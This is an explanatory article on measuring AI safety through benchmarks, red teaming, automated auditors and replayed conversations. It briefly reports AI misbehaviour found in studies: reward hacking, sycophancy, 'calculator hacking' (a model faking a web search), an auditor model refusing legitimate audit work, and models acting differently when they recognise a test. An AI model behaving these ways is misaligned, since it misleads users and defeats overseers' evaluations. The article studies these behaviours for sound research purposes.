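Changing the mix of requests can also reverse rankings in real benchmarks, as it did in the made-up example of chemistry and fraud requests. In AIR-BENCH Live, Grok 4.3 is much safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on fraud but much less safe on adult content. The first two rows of the table show the benchmark's average safety scores, where higher is safer, and the other rows combine these scores in different proportions.

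| Requests | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Adult content | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 80% fraud, 20% adult content | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Half of each | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 20% fraud, 80% adult content | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Grok ranks ahead if fraud requests make up more than about 49% of the list. The right mix depends on how the model will be used. A bank would want to test mostly fraud requests, and a company that makes an app for teenagers would want to test more requests for adult content.

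Testers often give some kinds of harm more weight than others without meaning to. AIR-BENCH Live divides harm into 335 narrow risks and uses eight requests for each, so a broad category with 20 narrow risks counts ten times as much as one with two. The latest update added 21 narrow risks, mainly in security and manipulated media, which gave those areas more weight in the overall score.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each category of request by how often it occurs in real use, because a 1% failure rate matters more for a common kind of request than for a rare one. But frequency alone would give almost no weight to requests about biological weapons, so the weights should also reflect how much harm a failure could do. People will disagree about the weights, and publishing the failure rate for each category lets them apply their own.

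Rankings can differ even more between tests of different kinds of misbehavior. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four tests of AI agents. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to planted instructions. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two tests had a statistically significant relationship between their rankings. This result gives little support for averaging the four scores into one measure of safety, though 12 models are too few to show that the rankings are unrelated.

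### Small and uneven lists

Public lists are also small. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common ones have 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many studies use only 40, 50, 100 or 159 of them, often without explaining how they chose them. So two studies that both report results on HarmBench may share few requests.

Beyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with OpenAI's comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presented o1 as better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts from a chart. On 313 harmful requests, o1 responded safely to 274 and Claude to 247, a significant difference (p = 0.004). On 250 harmless requests, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, which is not significant (p = 0.12). When people judged the responses to the harmful requests, they rated 92% of o1's and 90% of Claude's as safe, which is also not a significant difference.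 Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall finding sound because larger internal tests supported it, but outsiders cannot check those tests.

They also give arguments for small lists. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so requiring large lists would exclude many academic researchers. Fifty requests were enough to show that one family of attacks worked extremely well. In tests of ability, a model's score on 100 carefully chosen questions can closely predict its score on more than 15,000. Machine learning has also progressed for years while using flawed measures.

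These are good reasons to use a small list for developing an attack or showing a large effect, but much weaker reasons to use one for ranking two models whose failure rates are a few points apart. Choosing 100 representative questions also requires a much larger set to choose from, which red teaming mostly lacks.

### Requests that a model has seen before

A low failure rate on a public list of test requests can mean that a model learned to refuse those particular requests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, warns that this can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers keep the training methods that improve their scores on popular tests, so models can become specialized to a test without training on its questions.

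*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) searched the output of four base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots, for questions from 20 public tests. It reports that leakage worsened sharply within a month in late 2026. Such a search can reveal contamination but cannot rule it out, because a model may have been trained on questions that don't appear in its output.

New requests give more direct evidence about safety than requests taken from public tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which filter what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Performance fell by as much as 57.2% on new requests. The study suggests contamination as a possible reason, meaning that the models may have been trained on the public tests, but the new requests may also have been harder.

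AIR-BENCH Live makes a similar comparison for chatbots, replacing the 2024 requests with newly generated English ones and using the same judge for both. The average safety score of 14 models fell by 0.06, but the change varied widely between models. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and Grok 4.3 only from 0.74 to 0.72, so Grok overtook Kimi. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 0.9. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions, but on the new version their developers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model.

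Kimi's fall is what one would expect if the model had learned the old requests, but it doesn't prove that the model had. The new requests were meant to be more realistic and effective, and half included a known attack technique, so a model with weaker defenses would also have fallen further.

To separate familiarity from difficulty, a tester can write all the requests at the same time, divide them at random, publish one part and keep the other private. The two parts then differ in difficulty only by chance. If a later model fails on 6% of the public requests and 16% of the private ones, familiarity is a likely explanation. As with models A and B, detecting that gap takes about 150 requests in each part.

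### Building a better list

A good list of test requests starts with a written description of the requests it should represent, including the kinds of harm and the share of each. Testers can write more requests than they need for each kind, have someone else check that answering them would break the stated policy, and draw the final list at random. The confidence interval then applies to a known collection of requests, though that collection may still differ from what real attackers ask for.

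Each request also needs several wordings. If testers want only the average failure rate, they can prepare three wordings of every request and pick one at random, giving both models the same one. For a fixed number of attempts, this is usually more precise than using every wording of fewer requests, because a model that fails on one wording of a request is more likely to fail on the others. To find out which requests get different results when reworded, testers have to send all three wordings, at least for part of the list. Testers who use fixed wordings still won't learn how often each model would fail if they adapted the wording to it.

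Keeping part of the list private protects that part from being used in training, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing harmless requests like the one about website subscriptions. To let outsiders check, testers can publish a random sample of the private requests after each round and replace those with new ones. They should also replace private requests after a few uses, because testing a model through its developer's own service reveals the requests to that developer.

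## The skill of the tester

When testers can adapt their wording to the target, the failure rate depends on how well they do so as well as on the model. Suppose volunteers with one afternoon get model A to fail on 6% of requests, and specialists with a month get model B to fail on 16%. Nobody could tell from those figures which model is safer, because the specialists might have made A fail far more often than the volunteers did.

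### Human testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes 38,961 attacks, written by 324 US crowdworkers and released by Anthropic in 2022. In each attack, a worker had a short conversation with a model and picked the more harmful of two responses at every turn. The workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

People often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among them and the original workers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, according to an automated harmlessness score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

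The workers differed widely in skill and effort. About 50 of them made 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Some repeatedly filled in the same template, probably because they were paid per task. If attacks by the same worker had a correlation of only 0.05 with each other, 600 of those attacks would provide about as much information about testers in general as 19 attacks by 19 different people.

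Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. This made it unlikely that the best testers would all face the same model. A reanalysis that adjusted for each worker's skill and output left the main comparisons unchanged. The 35% figure is less reliable, because other workers could have produced a different one. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that is absent from the crowdworkers' data.

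Public competitions attract an even wider range of people. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with puzzles such as getting a protected chatbot to reveal a secret. The median user made 18 attempts and one user made 37,698. About 41% of users never solved any of the 30 challenges.

Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. The success rate per attempt depends heavily on where persistent users spent their time. The hardest challenge drew over a quarter of all attempts, and 0.03% of those succeeded. Without that challenge, the rate would have been about 2.6%.

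### People and software

Crucible users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation probably explains only part of this gap. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write attack software may be better testers anyway. The researchers also classified sessions partly by number of requests, labeling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly mostly ended up in the manual group.

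*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two further reasons why such comparisons are difficult. Many entrants in an open competition are beginners or repeat the same attempt, so the average entrant is a poor measure of what people can do. A program can also make so many attempts that it finds more failures per hour than a person, even with a much lower success rate per attempt.

Automated testers have become very good. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find ways of hijacking AI agents. The researchers tested it on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack per scenario, and did better when it could test attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human competitors.

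Part of an automated tester's advantage comes from learning during the attack. In a separate experiment by Wallace and colleagues, one attacking model succeeded more often when it queried the target one attempt at a time and saw each result than when it made the same number of queries independently. The advantage grew with the number of queries. A success rate over *k* independent attempts can therefore understate what a tester who learns could do with *k* attempts. Defenses that their developers reported as strong have failed against testers who adapted to them.

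### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how an attack's success depends on the general ability of the attacking and target models. They tested more than 600 pairs of models on the same 50 HarmBench requests with the same four attack methods, allowing up to 25 attempts per request. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that a refusal to take part would not look like a lack of skill. For each pair, they used the success rate of the best method.

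Their measure of ability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and most targets with higher scores failed less often. The typical relationship was

logit(failure rate) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79,

where *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The table gives the failure rates that this formula predicts.

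| Attacker's exam score | Target scoring 40% | Target scoring 60% | Target scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 65% | 31% | 8% |

The targets rank in the same order against both attackers, but the size of the gaps between targets depends on the attacker. The first target fails about 3.5 times as often as the second against the weaker attacker and about twice as often against the stronger one, yet the gap in percentage points grows from 12 to 34.

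A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of open models also closely matched the results for newer Google and OpenAI models, which is good evidence that the pattern holds beyond a few targets. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refused too readily in general and that Meta may have trained Llama 3 8B against attacks like these.

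They also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. The forecast assumes that a human attacker scores 89.8% on the exam and never gets better at attacking. This assumption is weak because people can learn new methods and use better tools. Attack success correlated more strongly with the exam's social science questions than with its science and engineering ones, perhaps because persuasion matters, but a multiple-choice exam measures persuasion only indirectly.

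A tester can also improve by training specifically to attack, and an exam score may not reflect that improvement. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained on a particular target have often done poorly against newer targets. GPT-Red seems to be an exception, since Wallace and colleagues report that it also worked on targets and scenarios it had not been trained on.

### Automated auditors

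Some automated testers look for other kinds of misbehavior as well as compliance with harmful requests. The best known is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model receives a short description of what to investigate, called a seed instruction. It then invents a situation and plays both the user and any software that the model being tested tries to operate. A judge model scores the transcript.

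In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test two targets with two auditors. They ran 20 audits for each combination and averaged the scores of three judges on a scale from 1 to 10. In some audits, they gave the auditor a real codebase to make its invented situations more realistic. The table shows the average scores for sycophancy (higher is worse), which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user.

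| Auditor | Codebase | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | No | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | 6.50 | 2.80 |

With the codebase, Grok looks slightly worse than DeepSeek when GPT-5.6 is the auditor, but much better when Grok is the auditor. The reversal could be chance, because the gap with the GPT-5.6 auditor is 0.9 points, only about 1.2 standard errors. But the two auditors' gaps differ by 4.6 points, more than four standard errors, so the choice of auditor clearly affects how far apart the targets seem.

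The effect of changing the auditor depends on the target model, which statisticians call an interaction. Switching from the GPT-5.6 auditor to the Grok auditor raises DeepSeek's score by 2.4 points and lowers Grok's by 2.2, so no single correction for the auditor's skill would work for both targets.

The auditor's starting information can matter even more. Slater and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which the target uses an unintended workaround on a coding task that it can't properly complete. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok, the average score was 1.7. It rose to 6.1 when the auditor also received the abstract of a paper on a similar test and transcripts of Grok taking that test. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. The increase disappeared with a different set of seed instructions for the same behavior.

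Supplying the codebase had the opposite effect. When Grok audited itself, its reward hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. The codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, in which case the lower score understates the problem, or Grok may behave better in realistic situations, in which case the lower score is more accurate. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it rewrote Petri's seed instructions to make them more realistic. *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that several target models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some no longer detected opportunities to act. Anthropic also warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on how many of the 181 seed instructions could bring out a given behavior.

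The length of an audit varies between studies, from 10 turns in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) to up to 30 in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) and up to 60 in the study by Slater and colleagues. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) also used 30 turns, but stopped the auditor from going back to try a different approach, which Petri normally allows. Scores from these studies are not comparable even if the seed instructions are the same.

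Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such settings directly with Bloom, a related tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behavior. They ranked four Claude models by their tendency to favor themselves when judging, then changed the settings and ranked them again. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings.

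Agreement was 0.63 across conversations of 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns, and 0.38 across four levels of reasoning effort by the evaluating model. Neither figure was significantly better than chance at the 5% level, although four models are too few for a powerful test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, so the uncertainty was mostly about the other three. Models tended to show less bias in longer conversations, where they had a chance to correct themselves.

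An auditor can also fail in ways that have nothing to do with the target. GPT-5.6 refused to run the audits for harmful compliance unless it had the codebase, so Slater and colleagues left its results for that behavior out of their analysis. In one sycophancy audit, the Grok auditor wrote its commands in the wrong format, so no audit took place, but the target still received the best possible score, an error that can't be detected from the averages alone.

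Petri 3.0, released in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), separates the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently. This should make it easier to repeat an audit with a second auditor, which Slater and colleagues recommend doing in a pilot study.

### Testers that suit one target better

Suppose a tester spends a month developing attacks on model A and then runs them on both A and B. A fails on 30% of requests and B on 10%. Another tester spends a month developing attacks on B, and with these attacks A fails on 12% of requests and B on 35%. Each tester ran the same attacks on both models, yet A looks less safe in the first test and B in the second. It is fairer to compare A's 30% with B's 35%, because each rate comes from attacks developed on the model in question.

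Attacks transfer better between some models than others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models and compared every pair. An attack that worked well on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented ordinary prompts in similar ways internally. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, though it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones. Making two models more alike also increased transfer, which suggests that the similarity is a cause. A tester who has practiced on one company's model may therefore find more failures in closely related models than in a rival company's.

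The best attack method can also depend on how robust the target is. In experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, two of the four attack methods did worse than the other two overall but better against the more robust targets. A tester who picked the method with the highest average would have made those targets look safer than they were.

A comparison is also unfair if one of the models was trained against the tester. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, so using GPT-Red to compare GPT-5.6 with another company's model would favor GPT-5.6, even if GPT-Red made the same number of attempts on both.

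### Separating skill from resistance

The most direct remedy is to have every tester attack every target with equal effort and publish the full table of results. Effort can be measured in attempts, hours or money. These measures can give different results when both people and programs are involved, so the choice should depend on the threat model. Each tester should get the same budget for developing attacks on each target. People who attack target A first may use what they learned against target B, so half of them should start with B.

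A full table can be summarized by the average over testers, which describes a typical attacker, or by the highest rate for each target, which describes the best one. Panfilov and colleagues use the highest rate when comparing targets, because one strong attacker is enough to break into a system. This rate tends to rise as more testers take part, much as the rate at *k* attempts rises with *k*, so the same number of testers must attack every target.

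Full tables are expensive when the testers are people, and in public competitions the entrants often choose their own targets. A statistical model can partly fill the gaps. The simplest comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Applied to red teaming, it is

logit(*p*) = tester's skill − target's resistance,

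where *p* is the probability that the tester succeeds. Chess players' Elo ratings use the same formula in different units.

Suppose novices succeed against model A 10% of the time and experts succeed against model B 30% of the time. Both groups also attack a third model, C, where novices succeed 5% of the time and experts 40%. On the logit scale, the experts' advantage on C is 2.54. Adding this to the novices' result on A gives a predicted success rate of 58% for experts attacking A, almost twice their rate against B. A is therefore probably less safe than B, despite its lower measured failure rate.

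This calculation works only because both groups attacked C. If no tester or chain of testers connects two targets, the data can't show whether a high failure rate comes from a skilled tester or a weak target. Random error also adds up, because the prediction for A depends on three measured rates.

The model also assumes no interaction between tester and target, so every tester would rank the targets in the same order. When that assumption is badly wrong, the resistance scores can hide that B is very weak against one kind of tester. A good check is to fit the model to some of the results and see how well it predicts the rest. Slater and colleagues avoided the assumption by estimating a separate effect for each pair of auditor and target. That describes their data more faithfully, but it doesn't give either target a single resistance score.

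### What a failed campaign shows

An adaptive campaign of 100 attempts counts as one trial. According to Kaur, a second trial has to start over with a different person or random seed and use nothing from the first. If five such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 45%, however many attempts each one contains.

Five trials may seem too few to be useful, but a good campaign can provide much more evidence than a single prompt. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Kaur's measure of the evidence from one failed campaign, in bits, is

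|log₂((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))|.

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a campaign fails 10% of the time against an unsafe model and 90% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, since each bit halves the odds. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without the model failing to provide as much evidence.

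With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5, which is 0.58 bits of evidence. Five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, still less than one campaign in the first case. A successful campaign is also less informative, multiplying the odds by only about 1.06, compared with nine in the first case. In both cases, the tester could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate against unsafe models.

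An extremely strong tester can be a poor one for ranking models. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. Recording only whether it succeeds would therefore reveal little about which of them is safest. The number of attempts it needed might be more informative.

Estimating *q*₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. If a tester can't find the weakness in that model, not finding it in another is little evidence that the other model lacks it. Kaur points out that AI companies often build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the weakness in them.

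Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by using system prompts to give Claude models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as a conversation went on. They then checked whether Bloom scored these models higher than the unaltered versions. It did for nine traits. The unaltered model turned out to show the tenth, self-promotion, about as often as the altered one.

The control also showed differences between testers. The altered and unaltered models differed by about one point on the cheerfulness trait when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about six points when Gupta and colleagues used other models to run them. Someone who used only GPT-5 to test an unfamiliar model could easily have missed the trait.

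A few campaigns against a control give only a rough estimate of *q*₁. If a tester succeeds in 9 out of 10, the Wilson interval is 60% to 98%. With *q*₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the real target could provide from 1.2 to 5.7 bits of evidence. The tester also needs an estimate of *q*₀, which is harder to get because someone has to decide which models are acceptably safe. A control may also be easier to catch than the real target, especially if the target can recognize a test.

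Finding a weakness in a control also doesn't show that a tester can rank ordinary models, whose differences may be much smaller. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias audits on ten leading models and included a positive control. The audits agreed on which model was most biased no more often than expected by chance. To show that they can rank models, a tester would have to correctly order several control versions of a model that have the same weakness to different known degrees.

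## From failures found to overall robustness

People who look up a failure rate usually want to know about robustness, which is how well a model resists misbehaving across all the attackers and situations it may face, including untested ones. Even a tester who could rank models correctly on any list of requests would know only how the models behave on such lists.

### Four quantities

People use the word "safety" for at least four different quantities:

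- the test rate, which is the share of test requests on which the model fails
- the rate in ordinary use, which is the share of all real conversations in which the model misbehaves
- the rate against a determined attacker, which is the chance that someone with a stated amount of skill, time and money gets what they want
- whether any failure exists at all.

A model's failure rate on test requests, its failure rate in ordinary use, and a persistent attacker's chance of success can be very different. Suppose model A has a 6% chance of failing on each attempt at any test request. If one real conversation in 10,000 contains a request like those and A never fails otherwise, it will fail in about six of every million conversations. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at one request has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once.

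One confirmed failure proves that a model can fail but doesn't reveal any of the three rates, because the failure might have taken an expert a month to find and might never come up in ordinary use. There is also rarely any doubt that a model can fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many requests that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful response. For most models, it is more useful to ask how hard failures are to find than whether they exist.

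### The premises behind a low rate

A low test rate doesn't establish a low rate in ordinary use or against an attacker, and it doesn't show that no failures exist. The argument from a low test rate to robustness needs several premises:

1. The model failed on few of the test requests.
2. The test had enough independent requests to show that the true rate on such requests is also low.
3. The requests that the model will meet in use are like those in the test.
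4. The model resists new wordings and new attacks as well as it resisted the ones in the test.
5. The model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test.

The test result supplies only the first premise. Kaur calls the next three statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalization, and proves that distributional validity is necessary. Without it, a model could pass any number of test requests and still have almost any failure rate on a different mix of requests.

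Suppose a model fails on every request of one kind and on no others. That kind makes up one in 100,000 of the requests that testers draw from, but 99% of the requests that users send. A test of 520 requests would find no failures 99.5% of the time, yet the model would fail on 99% of users' requests.

Nobody expects real lists to be that unlucky, but the proof shows that testers need some assumption linking the test to actual use. A fairly weak one can be enough. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as on the list, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate on the list. The upper bound of 0.57% from 520 independent requests without a failure would then become 5.7%. This doesn't work for kinds of request that the list leaves out, and it gives little protection against attackers, who look for the requests that testers missed.

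### How much a clean result should change belief

Because of problems like these, some people have concluded that safety benchmarks show almost nothing. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research unit, accepts most of the criticism but calls this conclusion an overcorrection. A test with no failures is evidence of safety, and anyone can calculate how strong that evidence is.

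The calculation compares two possibilities, that the model fails at a rate *p*ᵤ or at a safer rate *p*ₛ. Kaur sets *p*ₛ at half of *p*ᵤ, because developers often claim to have halved a failure rate. If a test of *n* independent requests finds no failures, the odds that the model has the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ))ⁿ.

AdvBench has 520 requests. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 0.073, so a test with no failures divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the formula gives 0.77, and that probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

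The table also shows the effect of finding exactly one failure in the 520 requests, and how many requests a test with no failures needs to divide the odds by ten.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 | Clean requests needed to divide the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Divides the odds by 14 | Divides the odds by 6.8 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Divides the odds by 1.3 | Multiplies the odds by 1.5 | 4,602 |
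| 0.01% and 0.005% | Divides the odds by 1.03 | Multiplies the odds by 1.9 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | Divides the odds by 1.003 | Multiplies the odds by 2.0 | 460,514 |

When the higher rate is about 0.13%, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, and each changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. For rarer harms, the single failure is stronger evidence. Kaur's main reply to the critics is that the clean result is stronger for more common harms.

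This reply is less striking than it sounds, because once the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 requests also favors the safer rate. A model with the higher rate would probably have failed more often. At 1%, then, Kaur's finding that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure only means that both results favor the safer rate and the clean result favors it more.

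The calculation also covers only the two rates it compares. A model that fails on 0.5% of requests would have only a 7% chance of passing all 520, and one that fails on 1% would have only a 0.5% chance. Passing all 520 therefore suggests that the true failure rate is below 0.5%.

How much the odds need to change depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks the two rates are equally likely and that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The odds of the higher rate then have to fall to 1 to 100 before release. That takes 915 requests without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

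Kaur assumes that a test can feasibly include at most 100,000 requests. Even a test that large cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than ever larger lists of requests. A tester needs far fewer trials if their attacks work much better on unsafe models than on safe ones.

These figures all assume that the requests are approximately independent. If the 520 requests instead come in groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effect of a clean result at the 1% rate falls from a factor of 14 to about 3.6 under a beta-binomial model, which accounts for the grouping.

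### Test requests and ordinary requests

Kaur also measured how closely two popular lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared the words in the texts, and the other compared their meanings, as represented by a small language model. Higher scores mean greater similarity.

Requests within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their average similarity to real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. On another measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

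Requests for help with crimes naturally resemble each other more than they resemble questions about homework or recipes. Similar texts can also have very different chances of making a model fail. The measurements show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but they don't show how far a failure rate on the benchmarks would be from the rate in ordinary use.

They also do not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Most people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were not attacking a model, so a good list of attacks should look different from their queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and thinks building one is more urgent than making the existing benchmarks longer.

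### Forecasting rare failures

A small test can miss rare failures even if its queries are drawn from the right distribution. If a chatbot answers billions of queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million queries would occur thousands of times a day. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such failures from a few hundred or a thousand queries.

Instead of recording only whether each query caused a failure, they estimate the probability that it would, which they call its elicitation probability. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods, suggests that a quantity called the elicitation score should rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of queries. For a query with elicitation probability *p*, the score is

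−log(−log *p*).

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If *p* is the riskiest query's chance of causing a failure, multiplying the number of queries by ten has reduced −log *p* by a third. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The model might never fail during a test of 1,000 queries, yet someone who found the riskiest query in 100,000 and repeated it a few hundred times would almost certainly get a harmful response.

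Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the query counts they tried, 72% were that close, but some of the others missed so badly that the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of 50. A simpler method had an average error of a factor of 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

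Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked whether they contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error in that experiment was equivalent to a factor of only 1.5.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far short of billions. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when that distribution changes, and they point out that real attackers adapt. Feng and colleagues' SABER method has a similar limit, although it forecasts the results of more attempts at the same requests rather than of more requests.

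Other methods estimate how often rare failures occur by making them more common during the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers altered a model so that it gave harmful responses more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each response to correct for how much more likely that version was to produce it. With 500 samples, this technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000 for a given request. At that rate, sampling the original model 500 times would find no failures 95% of the time.

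*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RARETRAP that needs no access to the model's internals. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe responses, and searches near them for prompts that produce worse responses. Suppose each round keeps the worst tenth. If, after three rounds, 30% of the prompts reach the target level of severity, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

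An ordinary automated attacker also searches for increasingly bad responses, but it doesn't measure how common they are. RARETRAP estimates this, but only for its own artificial distribution of prompts, which a second language model helps to define, and changing that second model changes the estimates. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. They tested RARETRAP on excessively long and repetitive responses, so its usefulness for harmful content is still unknown.

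### Replaying real conversations

Developers can estimate the rate in ordinary use more directly, because they have records of what users ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An automated judge then counts how often the new model misbehaves, which gives a forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the forecast by applying the same judge to real conversations with it.

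Researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. They compared replayed conversations with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models produce forbidden content. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

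The 54% figure is a reason for caution about red-teaming rates in general. Prompts chosen because they cause failures were little better than chance at predicting whether a new model would misbehave more or less in ordinary use. They may still show how the model copes with difficult requests, but that is different from how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations forecast rates no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

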